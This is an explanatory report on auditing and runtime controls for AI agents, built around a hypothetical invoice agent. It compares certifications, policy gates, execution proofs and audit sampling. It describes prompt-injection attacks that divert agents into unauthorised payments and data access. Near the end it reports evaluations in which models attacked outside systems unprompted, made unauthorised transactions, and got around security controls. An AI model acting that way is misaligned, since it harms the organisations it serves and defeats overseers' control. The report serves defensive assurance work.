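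The logging controls have the same limitation as CC7.2, since the vendor decides which activity in its logs counts as unexpected.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. A company that adopts it sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. Independent certification bodies then audit the company. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year.

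ISO sells the text, so a customer can't simply look up the requirements. One control in the annex covers event logs. It lets the company decide when its AI systems should record events, but requires them to do so at least while they are in use. The invoice vendor would therefore need some log of the agent's operation, but could largely decide what each entry contains. A log that shows only when the agent started and stopped would be nearly useless for finding out which records it read.

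Sensiba says that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns governance across an organisation, while AIUC-1 evaluates individual agents. Sensiba sells audits against both, so it has no obvious reason to disparage either. An ISO auditor may well look at the invoice agent as an example of how the vendor assesses risk, and would want to see that the vendor had identified prompt injection, chosen a response and checked whether it worked. But if the vendor's own test was poor, the auditor might find only that the vendor had carried out the test it planned.

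Governance is still worth auditing. An agent with good test results and no owner will get worse as people connect new tools to it. A company that has to reassess risks after every significant change is more likely to notice, for example, that an agent that could only read suppliers' emails can now reply to them.

The quality of these audits depends on who does them. According to ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, the work takes technical AI skills, auditing skills and knowledge of ethics, law and the client's industry, a combination one person doesn't naturally have. The new standard sets skill and independence requirements for certification bodies and gives the UK a basis for accrediting them. A buyer can therefore rule out the weakest certificates by taking a few minutes to check whether the bodies that issued them are accredited.

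The three schemes differ most in whether anyone tests the agent.

| Question | SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | STAR for AI | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it? | The AICPA and AIUC offer it jointly; AIUC issues the AIUC-1 certificate | The CSA lists the vendor in its registry | A certification body |
| What must the vendor do about agents? | Among other things, have outsiders test tool calls | Answer for the controls in the AI Controls Matrix | Manage AI risks and keep event logs |
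| Does an outsider test the agent? | Yes | Not in a self-assessment; at the second level the outside audit can be of management | The audit is of management, and may use the agent as an example |
| How often? | Behaviour at least every three months | Normally once a year for a self-assessment | Yearly audits within a three-year certificate |
| What does the buyer receive? | A certificate on the agent and assurance on the company's controls | A public entry with the vendor's answers | A certificate that names the scope of the management system |

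Some governments have also started to require audits of companies that develop AI models. Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires them for developers of large models from 2028. Such an audit might cover the company that built the invoice agent's model, but it would not examine the agent, its credentials or any customer's settings.

### What the invoice agent's customer would learn

Suppose the invoice vendor obtains all three and sends the documents to its customer along with its SOC 2 report. The customer would then know several things that a plain SOC 2 report might well not contain:

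- Within about the last three months, outsiders tried to make the agent misuse its tools, and AIUC considered the results good enough for a certificate.
- An auditor looked at the agent's production code, configuration and logs.
- The vendor has stated which controls it operates and which it expects of the model's host.
- The vendor has a process for assessing the agent's risks, and a certification body has audited that process.

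The first item is the most valuable because it concerns the agent's behaviour, but a pass only summarises the test results. If the agent resisted 880 of 900 attacks, the customer would want to know about the other 20 and whether any led to a payment. D004 calls for a report on tool-call testing, so the report should exist and the customer can ask for it. If a vendor shares the certificate but refuses to provide even a summary of the failures, the customer has reason to be careful.

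Other questions would remain open:

- What did the agent do with this customer's invoices?
- Are the customer's own settings safe, such as the mailbox it chose and the amount above which a person must approve a payment?
- Has anyone changed the model, the instructions or the tools since the last test?
- Did the tests use anything like the emails that this customer's suppliers send?

Customers configure agents differently, so it matters which settings were tested. If the testers used an approval limit of €1,000, a customer that raises it to €50,000 to save time is using a configuration that nobody has tested. The certificate is still correct, but it gives this customer less assurance than it seems to.

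A further limit of a test under D004 is that its result depends on how the vendor has defined the agent's scope. The tester looks for access to restricted information and for decisions beyond the intended scope. In the earlier case, the agent opened 400 of the 3,000 supplier records it was allowed to read. If the vendor had defined all 3,000 records as within scope, the test would have found no failure, but if the scope were only the record of the supplier whose invoice the agent was processing, the first unnecessary query would have been a failure.

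The test can be only as strict as the vendor's definition of what the agent is for. In *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit software company Caseware says that before an examination the vendor must consider its risks and what it wants to guard against, which later helps determine the criteria. She calls this "scope negotiation". AIUC-1 doesn't remove the negotiation, but it gives the customer a more precise question to ask: what did the testers treat as out of bounds?

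The vendor also chooses which agent to submit. KPMG's certificate is for aIQ Capture, and a customer shouldn't read it as covering other agents the firm uses. If the invoice vendor has a certified invoice agent and an uncertified one that answers suppliers' questions, a logo on its website won't show which agent is certified.

### The issuers' interests

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, which is an unusual number of roles for one company. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported that AIUC launched publicly with $15 million from investors. They presumably want the company to grow, and it can grow faster if more vendors pass.

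The counterargument is that insurance gives AIUC a reason to certify carefully. If it certifies an unsafe agent and then insures it, it may have to pay for the damage. A SOC 2 auditor has no comparable stake in what happens after the report, apart from reputation and possible lawsuits.

This argument is reasonable, but it is strongest if AIUC, rather than another insurer, bears a large share of the losses, and if most certified vendors buy its policies rather than wanting only the certificate. The policy may also exclude the harm that the customer cares about. For example, an insurer that never pays for leaked supplier records has little financial reason to test for leaks.

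D004 calls for third-party testers. AIUC is independent of the vendor whose agent it tests, but not of the standard, whose reputation suffers if certified agents fail. Letting other laboratories run the tests and publishing the pass marks would help considerably, because outsiders could then check whether AIUC had been lenient.

The ties among the other participants are close as well. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms, announced in May that its agents had obtained AIUC-1 certification after an audit by Schellman. In the same announcement, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani says that Fieldguide's platform supports AIUC-1 audits, so that auditors can now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Fieldguide therefore holds an AIUC-1 certificate and also helps to produce them. Nothing here suggests that Schellman did poor work, but Dattani's claim is stronger than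 periodic tests can justify, because a certificate can show that an agent passed certain tests but not that it is safe with every customer's data.

Vendors also pay their SOC 2 auditors and ISO certification bodies, and the AICPA writes the criteria for examinations that its members sell, so none of this is unique to AIUC. Bringing licensed accountants into AIUC-1 adds professional duties and peer review to the auditor's work, but it does less to safeguard the tests as long as AIUC runs them.

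Supporters of specific requirements can also argue that they would make reports harder to template. An auditor can copy last year's paragraph on access reviews and change the client's name. A test of a working agent is harder to copy because it should produce a record of particular prompts and responses that another agent wouldn't reproduce exactly. A dishonest firm could still invent such a record, and a lazy one could run the same irrelevant prompts on every client's agent, but peer reviewers would at least have something concrete to compare.

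### Few certificates and moving requirements

Adoption of AIUC-1 is at an early stage. When Sensiba had provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026, it counted five other firms in the scheme: Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. To become fully accredited, Sensiba had to carry out an audit while AIUC watched, and it did so for Cresta, which makes AI customer service software. KPMG became the first Big Four accounting firm with an AIUC-1 certificate only in August.

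A buyer who insisted on the certificate today would therefore exclude many good vendors. AIUC-1 is also too new to have a long record showing whether certified agents cause fewer incidents than others. Until it does, the case for it rests on the plausible idea that testing an agent is more informative than reading about it. Supporters can fairly reply that every scheme starts this way, and that SOC 2 became common because buyers asked for it.

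Buyers also may not settle on one scheme. Supkis Cheek predicted that without a US standard, many narrow sets of criteria would emerge for particular industries and technologies. The invoice vendor may soon have customers who each want a different certificate. It would then spend money on overlapping audits that it could have spent on limiting the agent's permissions. Sensiba sees room for savings because AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 have overlapping controls on governance and data security.

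Another worry is that specific requirements will become outdated. A rule about tool calls suits today's agents, but products may change in unforeseen ways, and a vendor could then meet every requirement without addressing the main risk. Broad criteria become outdated more slowly. For example, the 2017 Trust Services Criteria still apply sensibly to agents, and the AICPA is only now revising them.

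AIUC revises its standard often to keep it close to the products, but this makes certificates harder to compare. The invoice vendor might hold a certificate under the April 2026 version while a competitor holds one under a later version. A customer comparing them needs to know which version each certificate used and what changed between them. Combining AIUC-1 with SOC 2 is a sensible compromise because SOC 2's broad criteria can stay the same while AIUC-1's tests change.

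### Three months between tests

Quarterly testing is a clear improvement on an annual report because the latest test would be at most about three months old, plus the time it takes to report the results. The invoice agent would make roughly 450,000 tool calls between tests, compared with 1.2 million in the earlier example.

An agent can change a lot in that time. The vendor might pass a test on 1 July, and on 2 July someone might edit the agent's instructions so that it trusts any email with a purchase order number. Nobody outside the company would test the new version until October. In its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC agrees that performance degradation is among the risks of AI for financial institutions.

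Supporters could respond by requiring tests for each change as well as on a schedule. The vendor would rerun the attacks on tool calls before each new model, edited instruction or added tool went live, and the auditor would check under CC8.1 that it had done so. Rerunning the attacks would catch the edit of 2 July, and automation makes this affordable. It wouldn't catch changes that the vendor doesn't make or know about, such as an unannounced update by the model's host or a misleading note that the agent stores in its memory.

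Even a test on the morning of an attack would only show how the agent handled the testers' emails. A more convincing email from a supplier's hacked account that afternoon could still fool the agent, and the customer would lose money unless something stopped the payment.

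## The case for enforcing limits and gathering evidence while the agent runs

When the hacked supplier's email arrives that afternoon, a check between the agent and the payment system can stop the payment, which no report or certificate can do. The check can also leave a record for the customer to read the next day. People who take the third position conclude that only evidence produced while an agent is running can support a claim about what it does while running.

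*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) makes the fullest case for enforcing limits and gathering evidence while the agent runs. The same agent can take different steps on two runs of the same task, so there is no single behaviour to verify before deployment. ISACA's *Managing Malevolent AI Agents*, a blog post from a professional body for IT auditors, concludes that every tool call needs a policy check at runtime.

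A good test does make safe behaviour more probable, so the claim is too strong if taken literally. But if the invoice vendor says that last month the agent prepared no payment to an account missing from the supplier records, a customer needs evidence from last month to check this.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose supplier 4471 sends an invoice for €7,200 with a new bank account number, and the model returns a call to prepare a payment to that account. Without a gate, the program around the model would carry out the call. With one, the program first hands the call to a policy gate, which is separate code that holds the rules and can look up records but doesn't ask the model for its opinion. The gate could work as follows:

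1. **Identity.** The gate establishes which agent is calling and for which customer. Kaptein and colleagues suggest comparing a digital fingerprint of the agent's definition with the one on file, so that an agent whose instructions someone has edited can't start work until the vendor registers it again.
2. **Delegated authority.** The gate checks that the customer has authorised this agent to prepare payments, that the authorisation is still valid, and that €7,200 is within its limit.
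3. **Purpose.** The gate looks for an open invoice from supplier 4471 and compares the amounts.
4. **Data class.** The gate checks what kind of data the call would move and where. Bank details may go to the payment system, but not into an email.
5. **Decision.** If everything matched, the gate would allow the call. If the agent had tried to release the payment itself, the gate would block it. Here the account number differs from the one on file, so the gate sends the payment to a person, along with the invoice and both account numbers.
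6. **Effect and record.** If the person approves, the program makes the call. It then stores the gate's decision, the approver's name and the payment system's response.

When the gate refuses a call, the agent receives the reason in place of the tool's result and can try something else. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, built gates of this kind for an airline's booking agent. If one of their gates crashes, the call goes through. That is reasonable in an experiment that measures how much work the agent completes, but a payment gate should block the call if it crashes.

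The gate also has to be the only way to reach the payment system. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish enforced compliance, where every action must pass the gate, from voluntary compliance, where the agent can skip it. An agent that can write and run its own code might bypass even an enforced gate. The vendor can make this harder by keeping the payment credential behind the gate, where the agent's code can't read it, but Kaptein and colleagues still regard the problem as open.

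### Rules about sequences of calls

Ordinary access control checks each call separately. The invoice agent may be allowed to read bank details and to email suppliers, but if it reads bank details and then emails a supplier, it may be leaking data. To catch this, the gate has to check each call against what the agent has already done.

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function of four things: the agent, the steps it has taken so far, the step it proposes, and a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done. The function gives the probability, from 0 to 1, that the proposed step violates the policy. If several policies apply, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the gate combines them:

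v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

One of their example policies computes a score by dividing the sensitivity level of the most sensitive data the agent has read so far by the highest possible level. If the invoice agent has read data at level 3 of 4, an outgoing email scores 0.75. If a second policy gives the same email 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. The organisation decides what score makes the gate block the call or refer it to a person.

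These numbers look more exact than they are. The formula treats the policies as independent, which they often won't be, and nobody has shown that a score of 0.75 means that three in four such emails are violations. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. According to Kaptein and colleagues, most of the policies organisations need are simple yes-or-no rules, and the gate can apply them by storing a few values, such as the number of steps so far. For example, a limit of three supplier records per invoice would have stopped the agent at the fourth record, before it went on to read 400.

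### Which rules a gate can enforce

A gate needs a rule that code can apply before the action happens. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a way to identify which requirements can become such rules. First, the organisation rewrites the requirement so that it names the actor, the action, what the action affects, the condition, the gate's decision, the evidence kept and who is responsible. For example, "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" becomes a check that runs whenever the procurement agent creates an order. The condition is that the vendor is on the approved list, the evidence is a signed record of the decision, and the procurement department is responsible.

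Koch then asks how suitable the rule is for enforcement at runtime. It is a strong candidate if the harm must be prevented and is hard to undo, a machine can get the necessary facts before the action, the rule is precise and needs little human judgement, and the outcome can be logged clearly. He applies this test to a fictional procurement agent that compares quotes and drafts purchase orders.

| Requirement | Suitability for runtime enforcement | Where Koch places the work |
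|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive purchase orders | High | A restricted vendor directory and a check before each order |
| Purchases above €5,000 need human approval | High | A gate that holds the order until someone approves |
| The agent can access only the systems it needs | High to medium | Narrow credentials and a check on each tool |
| Every change can be attributed and replayed | Medium to high | Recording during operation, with storage and review afterwards |
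| Supplier rankings are fair, explainable and contestable | Low | Design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions |

The access limit is crisp because the gate can compare the system the agent is trying to reach with a list. There is no such list for fairness: two competent buyers could disagree about whether a ranking should favour a cheap supplier over a reliable one, and an unfair pattern may only show up over hundreds of rankings. The organisation could write a crisp substitute, such as "no supplier gets more than 40% of orders", and the gate would enforce it. But the rule could penalise the best supplier and still allow a biased ranking of the others. Koch warns about narrowing a broad requirement into a misleading rule of thumb in this way.

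The gate can enforce "pay only approved accounts" for the invoice agent, but enforcing "pay only what we owe" depends on having records of what was delivered. If the warehouse enters each delivery in a system that the gate can read, the gate can hold an invoice for goods that never arrived. For a consultant's invoice, someone has to say whether the advice was delivered.

Koch hasn't tested his proposed method on a real deployment. The distinction is still useful to a customer, because a vendor that claims its gate enforces "responsible purchasing" should be able to state the rules.

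### How well gates work in experiments

The closest test to the invoice agent is in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), which used a public benchmark where an agent does banking tasks on data containing hidden instructions meant to divert it. A gate allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or who already appeared in the account's transaction history. The gate reduced successful attacks from 46.5% to none of 288, although the agent tried to make the attacker's call in 122 of them. Repeating the user's request to the model, a defence that relies on the model's cooperation, still let 31.9% of attacks succeed.

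This is good evidence that a gate can block an attack even when the model is fooled. But the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's goal. In 8 of the 288 cases, the hidden instruction led the agent to pay someone already in the history, which the rule allowed. With a second model, this happened in 11 of 140 cases, and the payments totalled $41,250. Of that, $40,000 went out in four instalments during a task where the user had only asked a question.

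The gate had followed its policy. A stricter policy could require each payment to match a specific request, but Yu and colleagues didn't test one. They also point out that an attacker might get onto the list of known recipients by first sending the account a small payment, an attack the benchmark couldn't simulate. At the invoice vendor, a dishonest supplier already on file could bill twice for one delivery, and a gate that only compares account numbers would allow both payments.

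A gate can also lack a rule that the organisation thinks it enforces. Yu and colleagues used a language model to translate written policies into rules for the gate. One draft rule required customers to log in before any action, including the lookup that logs them in, so no conversation could have started. An automatic check caught this. Without such checks, 8 of 14 rules for an airline agent could never have worked. The translation also produced candidate rules from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections, and nothing alerts the operator when the gate leaves out a clause.

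Yu and colleagues work for the company that developed the gate, and they haven't released its code. They wrote the banking policy themselves because the benchmark has none, but they publish every rule they enforced, so others can at least judge whether the rules were reasonable.

Gates can improve the agent's work as well as its safety. In Reddy and colleagues' airline test, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message. Four gates raised the share of tasks that an older, cheap model completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, because the agent could try again after a gate blocked a mistake. The gates added little in a retail test where the tools already refused forbidden changes. If the customer's payment system already rejects unapproved accounts, a second check at the gate mostly guards against the first one failing.

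### Delay, false alarms and tired approvers

Speed is rarely a problem when ordinary code makes the decision. Yu and colleagues measured an average of three microseconds per check. Runs took 74% longer when a language model instead read the conversation before each change. Vendors will therefore be tempted to limit model-based checks to a few kinds of call, such as those that move money.

Refusals of legitimate work are a bigger drawback. The banking gate refused to pay a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. An invoice agent would have the same problem whenever a new supplier sends its first invoice. Across all the banking tasks without an attack, success fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks the difference could be due to chance. In a workplace messaging test, success fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. The rule allowed the agent to act only on people, channels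 and links that the user had named, but the tasks mostly required it to act on things it found by reading.

False alarm rates also vary a lot between rules. All 161 interventions by one of Reddy and colleagues' gates were correct, but only 5% of another gate's were. If the second gate intervened 20 times a day at the invoice vendor, about 19 of those interventions would be mistakes, and somebody would soon switch it off.

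Sending doubtful calls to a person avoids some wrong refusals but takes up that person's attention. If the gate escalated 2% of the invoice agent's 5,000 daily calls, someone would have to decide 100 cases a day. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a hurried reviewer with too much to read may approve calls without properly checking them. The reviewer sees the proposed payment but may not see the improper query three steps earlier that led to it.

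*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) describes a system that asks people for approval less often. The system labels data as trusted or untrusted, and treats anything the agent derives from untrusted data as untrusted too. A person has to approve an important action only if it depends on untrusted data. The agent can also ask the person to vouch for a source once, so an email with ten tasks might need one approval instead of ten. The system reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier system of the same kind. With no human approvals, earlier systems of this kind completed up to 30% fewer tasks than undefended agents.

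The saving comes with a risk, because if the accounts manager vouches for an email from a supplier's hacked account, the agent may act on everything in it. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that the person would approve correctly, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

### Fixed workflows as the alternative

If gates either let some attacks through or block useful work, it may be better to give the agent less freedom from the start. *How to approach governance of AI agents* (April 2026), a post on the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, argues for this in response to a security vendor who had called SOC 2 insufficient for AI. The lawyers might agree with the vendor's conclusion, but they reject its premise that an agent has no fixed behaviours and decides at runtime which tools to use.

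They argue that developers should define success and failure in code, set the workflow in advance, and approve each call the agent can make, and that the model should exercise judgement only within those limits. They call detection after the fact "the wrong layer to lean on", and compare relying on it to treating aviation safety as mainly a matter of investigating crashes.

The invoice vendor could follow this advice quite easily. Ordinary code would open each email and give the model the text. The model would return only the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the account number. The code would then look up the supplier, compare the bank details and prepare the payment. A hidden instruction could still make the model return a wrong amount, but it couldn't make the program open 400 supplier records, because the model wouldn't choose which records to open.

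This design also suits auditors because they can read the code and test each branch, and because the vendor's ordinary process for approving changes covers most of the system. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) reports the argument that fixed workflows vary less, are easier to debug and have more predictable costs when the stages of a task are stable and known in advance. Routine invoice processing is such a task.

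Fixed workflows have faults too, though. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, collected 783 reports of faulty workflow logic from 13 widely used software frameworks. In one incident, two steps kept passing work back and forth and ran up a bill of $47,000. Other workflows requested human confirmation at the wrong point. At the invoice vendor, such a fault could let a payment go out before the manager approves it.

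Developers can at least find many of these faults before release. Chen and colleagues built a tool that examines a workflow without running it. On 135 faulty workflows and their corrected versions, it found 84% of the faults, and 91% of its warnings were correct. It also found 36 previously unknown faults in real workflows. No comparable tool can list everything an agent might do if the agent chooses its own steps, because the sequence doesn't exist until the agent runs.

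The fixed workflow is less useful for unusual cases. An invoice might cover parts of two purchase orders, or a supplier might send a credit note with a question about an old payment. An agent could search for the other order and work out the split, but a fixed workflow would pass the case to a person unless the developers had foreseen it.

| | Fixed workflow | Agent behind a policy gate |
|---|---|---|
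| Hidden instruction in an invoice | Can corrupt the amount or account number that the model extracts | Can lead to any call that the gate's rules permit |
| Unusual invoice | Goes to a person unless developers planned for it | The agent can look for more information within the rules |
| Testing before release | Developers can test every branch | Developers can test the gate, but not every sequence of calls |
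| Characteristic failure | Steps in the wrong order or without an exit | A loose or missing rule, or a refusal of legitimate work |

Little direct evidence shows which approach is better overall. In Yu and colleagues' banking test, a defence that selected the permitted tools before each task reduced successful attacks to 11.8%, but it also lowered success on ordinary tasks from 79.2% to 58.3%. The gate did better on both measures. This is only weak evidence against the lawyers' approach, because a developer who plans a workflow carefully should choose tools better than an automatic filter.

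The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. The lawyers praise the control systems in modern aircraft that prevent a pilot from making dangerous manoeuvres. These systems act during the flight, between the pilot's input and the aircraft, just as a policy gate acts between the model's output and the payment system. The lawyers object mainly to giving agents broad freedom and detecting problems later. Kaptein and colleagues also prefer to check actions before they happen, and treat later review as a fallback. Koch adds that gates work best when designers have already restricted the agent's tools and credentials.

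Real automations already mix these approaches. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of public templates for the automation software n8n, distinguishes workflows where the model's output directly triggers an outside action, those where fixed logic comes in between, and those where the model only drafts text. For the invoice vendor, the sensible choice is a fixed workflow for routine invoices and an agent behind a gate for the exceptions. The agent would then make far fewer calls, and the manager could review the escalated ones properly.

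### Proof of Execution

Preventing bad payments protects the customer, but assurance also requires evidence that the gate was in place and worked. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes a way to produce this evidence for each run of an agent.

Every run has a "contract", a file that states who authorised the run, what the agent may do, which version of the rules applies and when the authorisation expires. The system divides the work among separate components. The model proposes an action, a gateway decides whether to allow it and signs the decision, and an "effector", the only component with the necessary credentials, carries out the action if it is allowed. Before acting, the effector must get confirmation that a recorder has stored the event in a tamper-evident log. Afterwards, a validator checks the record and issues a certificate if the record is in order.

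The certificate is meant to bind together five claims that a vendor would otherwise have to prove separately:

- A valid contract authorised the run.
- The gateway allowed every action that had an effect, and each action stayed within what it allowed.
- Refused actions had no lasting effect.
- The record is unaltered.
- Someone can replay the run from the saved inputs and get the same result.

Rhodes and Kang prove that anyone who obtains a certificate for a run that breaks one of these guarantees must either have broken the cryptography or benefited from a failure in the deployment. In simplified form, the probability of a false certificate is at most

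negligible + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

The first term covers forged signatures and similar attacks. The other three are the probabilities that an effect goes unrecorded, that a step used an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock went wrong. Cryptography doesn't reduce those three. If an engineer at the invoice vendor still has an old database password that works without the effector, someone could change supplier records while every certificate looks valid.

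In a test on one computer, a prototype's validator rejected all 10,000 simulated actions that bypassed the gateway and all 10,000 simulated changes to the stored record. It accepted all the unaltered records. The system added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. Even if the invoice agent were delayed that long on each of its 5,000 calls a day, the daily total would be less than 14 seconds.

The validator checks for exactly the missing decisions and broken links that these attacks create, which makes its perfect score less impressive. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge this and say the results confirm that the mechanism works, not that it is secure. They didn't test stolen keys, several connected servers or long runs with a large language model. They also work for the company that developed the system. The prototype shows that a system can produce such evidence with little overhead, but it doesn't yet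 show that the evidence would withstand a determined attacker at a real vendor.

A valid certificate also doesn't show whether the contract set sensible limits. If the contract lets the invoice agent read every supplier record, a run full of needless queries can still get a certificate. An audit against a vendor's own controls has the same weakness, but Proof of Execution gives the customer evidence about each run instead of a sample of runs.

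### Who runs the gate

Enforcing limits and gathering evidence at runtime is easiest for a company that runs its own agents. Kaptein and colleagues note that a customer who uses a vendor's agent may get only logs, with no way to intercept a call. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a similar loss of control when agents from different organisations interact, since no organisation can then impose its controls on the whole system.

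The invoice customer therefore depends on the vendor to operate the gate. The customer can ask the vendor whether its approval limit is a rule in the gate or only a sentence in the agent's instructions, which calls don't pass through the gate, and how many calls the gate refused last month. If the vendor also holds the keys that sign the decisions and seal the record, the customer has to trust the vendor not to misuse them, which is weaker assurance than evidence that someone other than the vendor can check.

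An independent auditor could reduce that dependence by looking for ways around the gate, submitting forbidden calls and reviewing who can change the rules. Runtime enforcement therefore still needs something like an attestation report. The gate's code may behave the same way every time, but if an administrator enters the wrong approval limit, the gate will enforce that limit.

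## Whether a past test period predicts what an agent will do

An auditor who checks the gate's approval limit learns what it was that day, but the customer wants to know what it will be afterward. People who rely on the existing criteria accept this gap for agents, as they do for other software, because they expect that controls that worked all year will probably work next month. People who want agent-specific requirements would shorten the gap by testing more often. People who want evidence from runtime doubt that any past test can support a claim about an agent that may act differently tomorrow. Which view is right depends largely on what the auditor sampled and what has changed since.

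### Sampling a control and sampling an agent's actions

When an auditor samples a control, each item is an occasion when someone should have acted. For example, the invoice vendor's manager should review access four times a year, so the auditor can check all four reviews and easily spot a missing sign-off.

An auditor sampling an agent's actions selects tool calls and checks whether the agent had permission to make each one. The invoice agent makes about 1.8 million calls a year. An unpermitted call looks like any other successful query with a valid credential and leaves no gap in the files, so the auditor has to work out which invoice the agent was processing and whether the query was related to it.

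A clean result for the reviews therefore can't stand in for a clean result for the calls.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose a fraction p of the agent's calls are unpermitted, and the auditor draws n calls at random and finds nothing wrong. Each call has a probability of 1 − p of being permitted. If the calls are independent, the probability that all n are permitted is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The auditor wants to know how large p could be without making a clean sample very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means a probability of 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

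p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies the formula to the invoice agent. The last column assumes that one call in 10,000 is in fact unpermitted.

| Calls sampled, all clean | Upper limit on the failure rate | Unpermitted calls a day at that limit | Chance that the sample would catch a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
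| 25 | 11% | About 560 | 0.25% |
| 60 | 4.9% | About 240 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 15 | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About one every two days | 95% |

An upper limit of 4.9% may be good enough for a control such as an access review, because a late review rarely does harm by itself and other controls may make up for it. But a single tool call can prepare a payment to a thief. If one call in 10,000 is unpermitted, the invoice agent makes about 180 unpermitted calls a year, and an auditor who samples 60 calls has a more than 99% chance of finding none of them.

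A sample of 30,000 calls would probably catch the problem. The agent makes that many calls in six days, but a person would need 1,000 hours to read them at two minutes each. If code can check whether a call was permitted, the auditor may as well run it on all 1.8 million. Auditors can also look first where trouble is likely, for example at queries about suppliers that had sent no invoice. This is much more efficient than random sampling if the auditor has guessed correctly what a failure looks like.

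### Failures that come in clusters

The formula assumes that each call fails or succeeds independently of the others, which is often wrong for agents. In the earlier example, one manipulated email led the invoice agent to open 400 supplier records in a morning. Suppose nothing else went wrong that year, so that about one call in 4,600 was unpermitted. An auditor who picks 25 days at random and reads all 125,000 calls made on them has only a 7% chance of including the bad day. If she misses it and enters the clean calls into the formula, she gets an upper limit of about one in 42,000, roughly a ninth of the true rate. She has 25 observations, one for each day, so she can only conclude that fewer than about 11% of days were bad.

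Real failures do cluster in a few runs. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models for the British government. After a security incident in its own tests, it reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions that went beyond what the tests allowed, all in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5, which took part in 43 of the runs, accounted for 17 of the actions, and the other two came from one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor who sampled actions only from the other 112 runs would have found no violations.

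### The same agent on another day

Even without an attack or an update, an agent may handle the same invoice correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a way to measure this. They run each task several times, compute the share of successful runs p̂, and score the task's consistency as

(2p̂ − 1)²

An agent that gets an invoice right in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64, and one that gets it right in five scores zero. An agent that fails every time scores 1, so a vendor should publish the agent's accuracy alongside this score.

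Rabanser and colleagues also compare an agent's sequences of actions across runs, and note that varying sequences make compliance audits harder. In another measure, they change details of the agent's surroundings that shouldn't matter, such as the date format in a database, and divide the accuracy after the change by the accuracy before it. If the invoice agent's accuracy fell from 90% to 81% because the date format in the supplier database changed, the agent would score 0.9.

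A study published in February 2026 tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, although accuracy had risen. This gives limited support to the doubts about relying on past tests, because the study doesn't cover later models or deliberate attacks.

### A change of model

AISI's comparison of three OpenAI models suggests how much changing the model can matter. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested the models in simulated cybersecurity exercises that specified which systems they were allowed to attack. Internet access appeared to be on by accident, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed. The researchers ran each of 100 scenarios five times, with another AI model simulating the responses to tool calls. They switched off the safeguards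 that OpenAI normally uses to block such attacks.

In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked an outside software project without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5 never did so, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. These aren't failure rates for ordinary use, because AISI chose scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour and tested without safeguards that would probably have stopped much of it. Still, GPT-6 Astra's rate was more than four times GPT-5.6 Sol's in the same test.

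OpenAI's own comparison had the opposite result. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its internal use, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had both models produce it. A monitoring model then flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking or getting around a security control. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but its test was larger than AISI's and closer to everyday work.

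The system card also compares the models on tasks with ambiguous instructions in realistic office software, and under prompt injection attacks by the security company Gray Swan.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: unrequested attack outside the exercise, safeguards off | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: serious flags in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| OpenAI: unauthorised transactions in office tasks | 38.0% | 6.8% |
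| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Gray Swan: at least one successful attack in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

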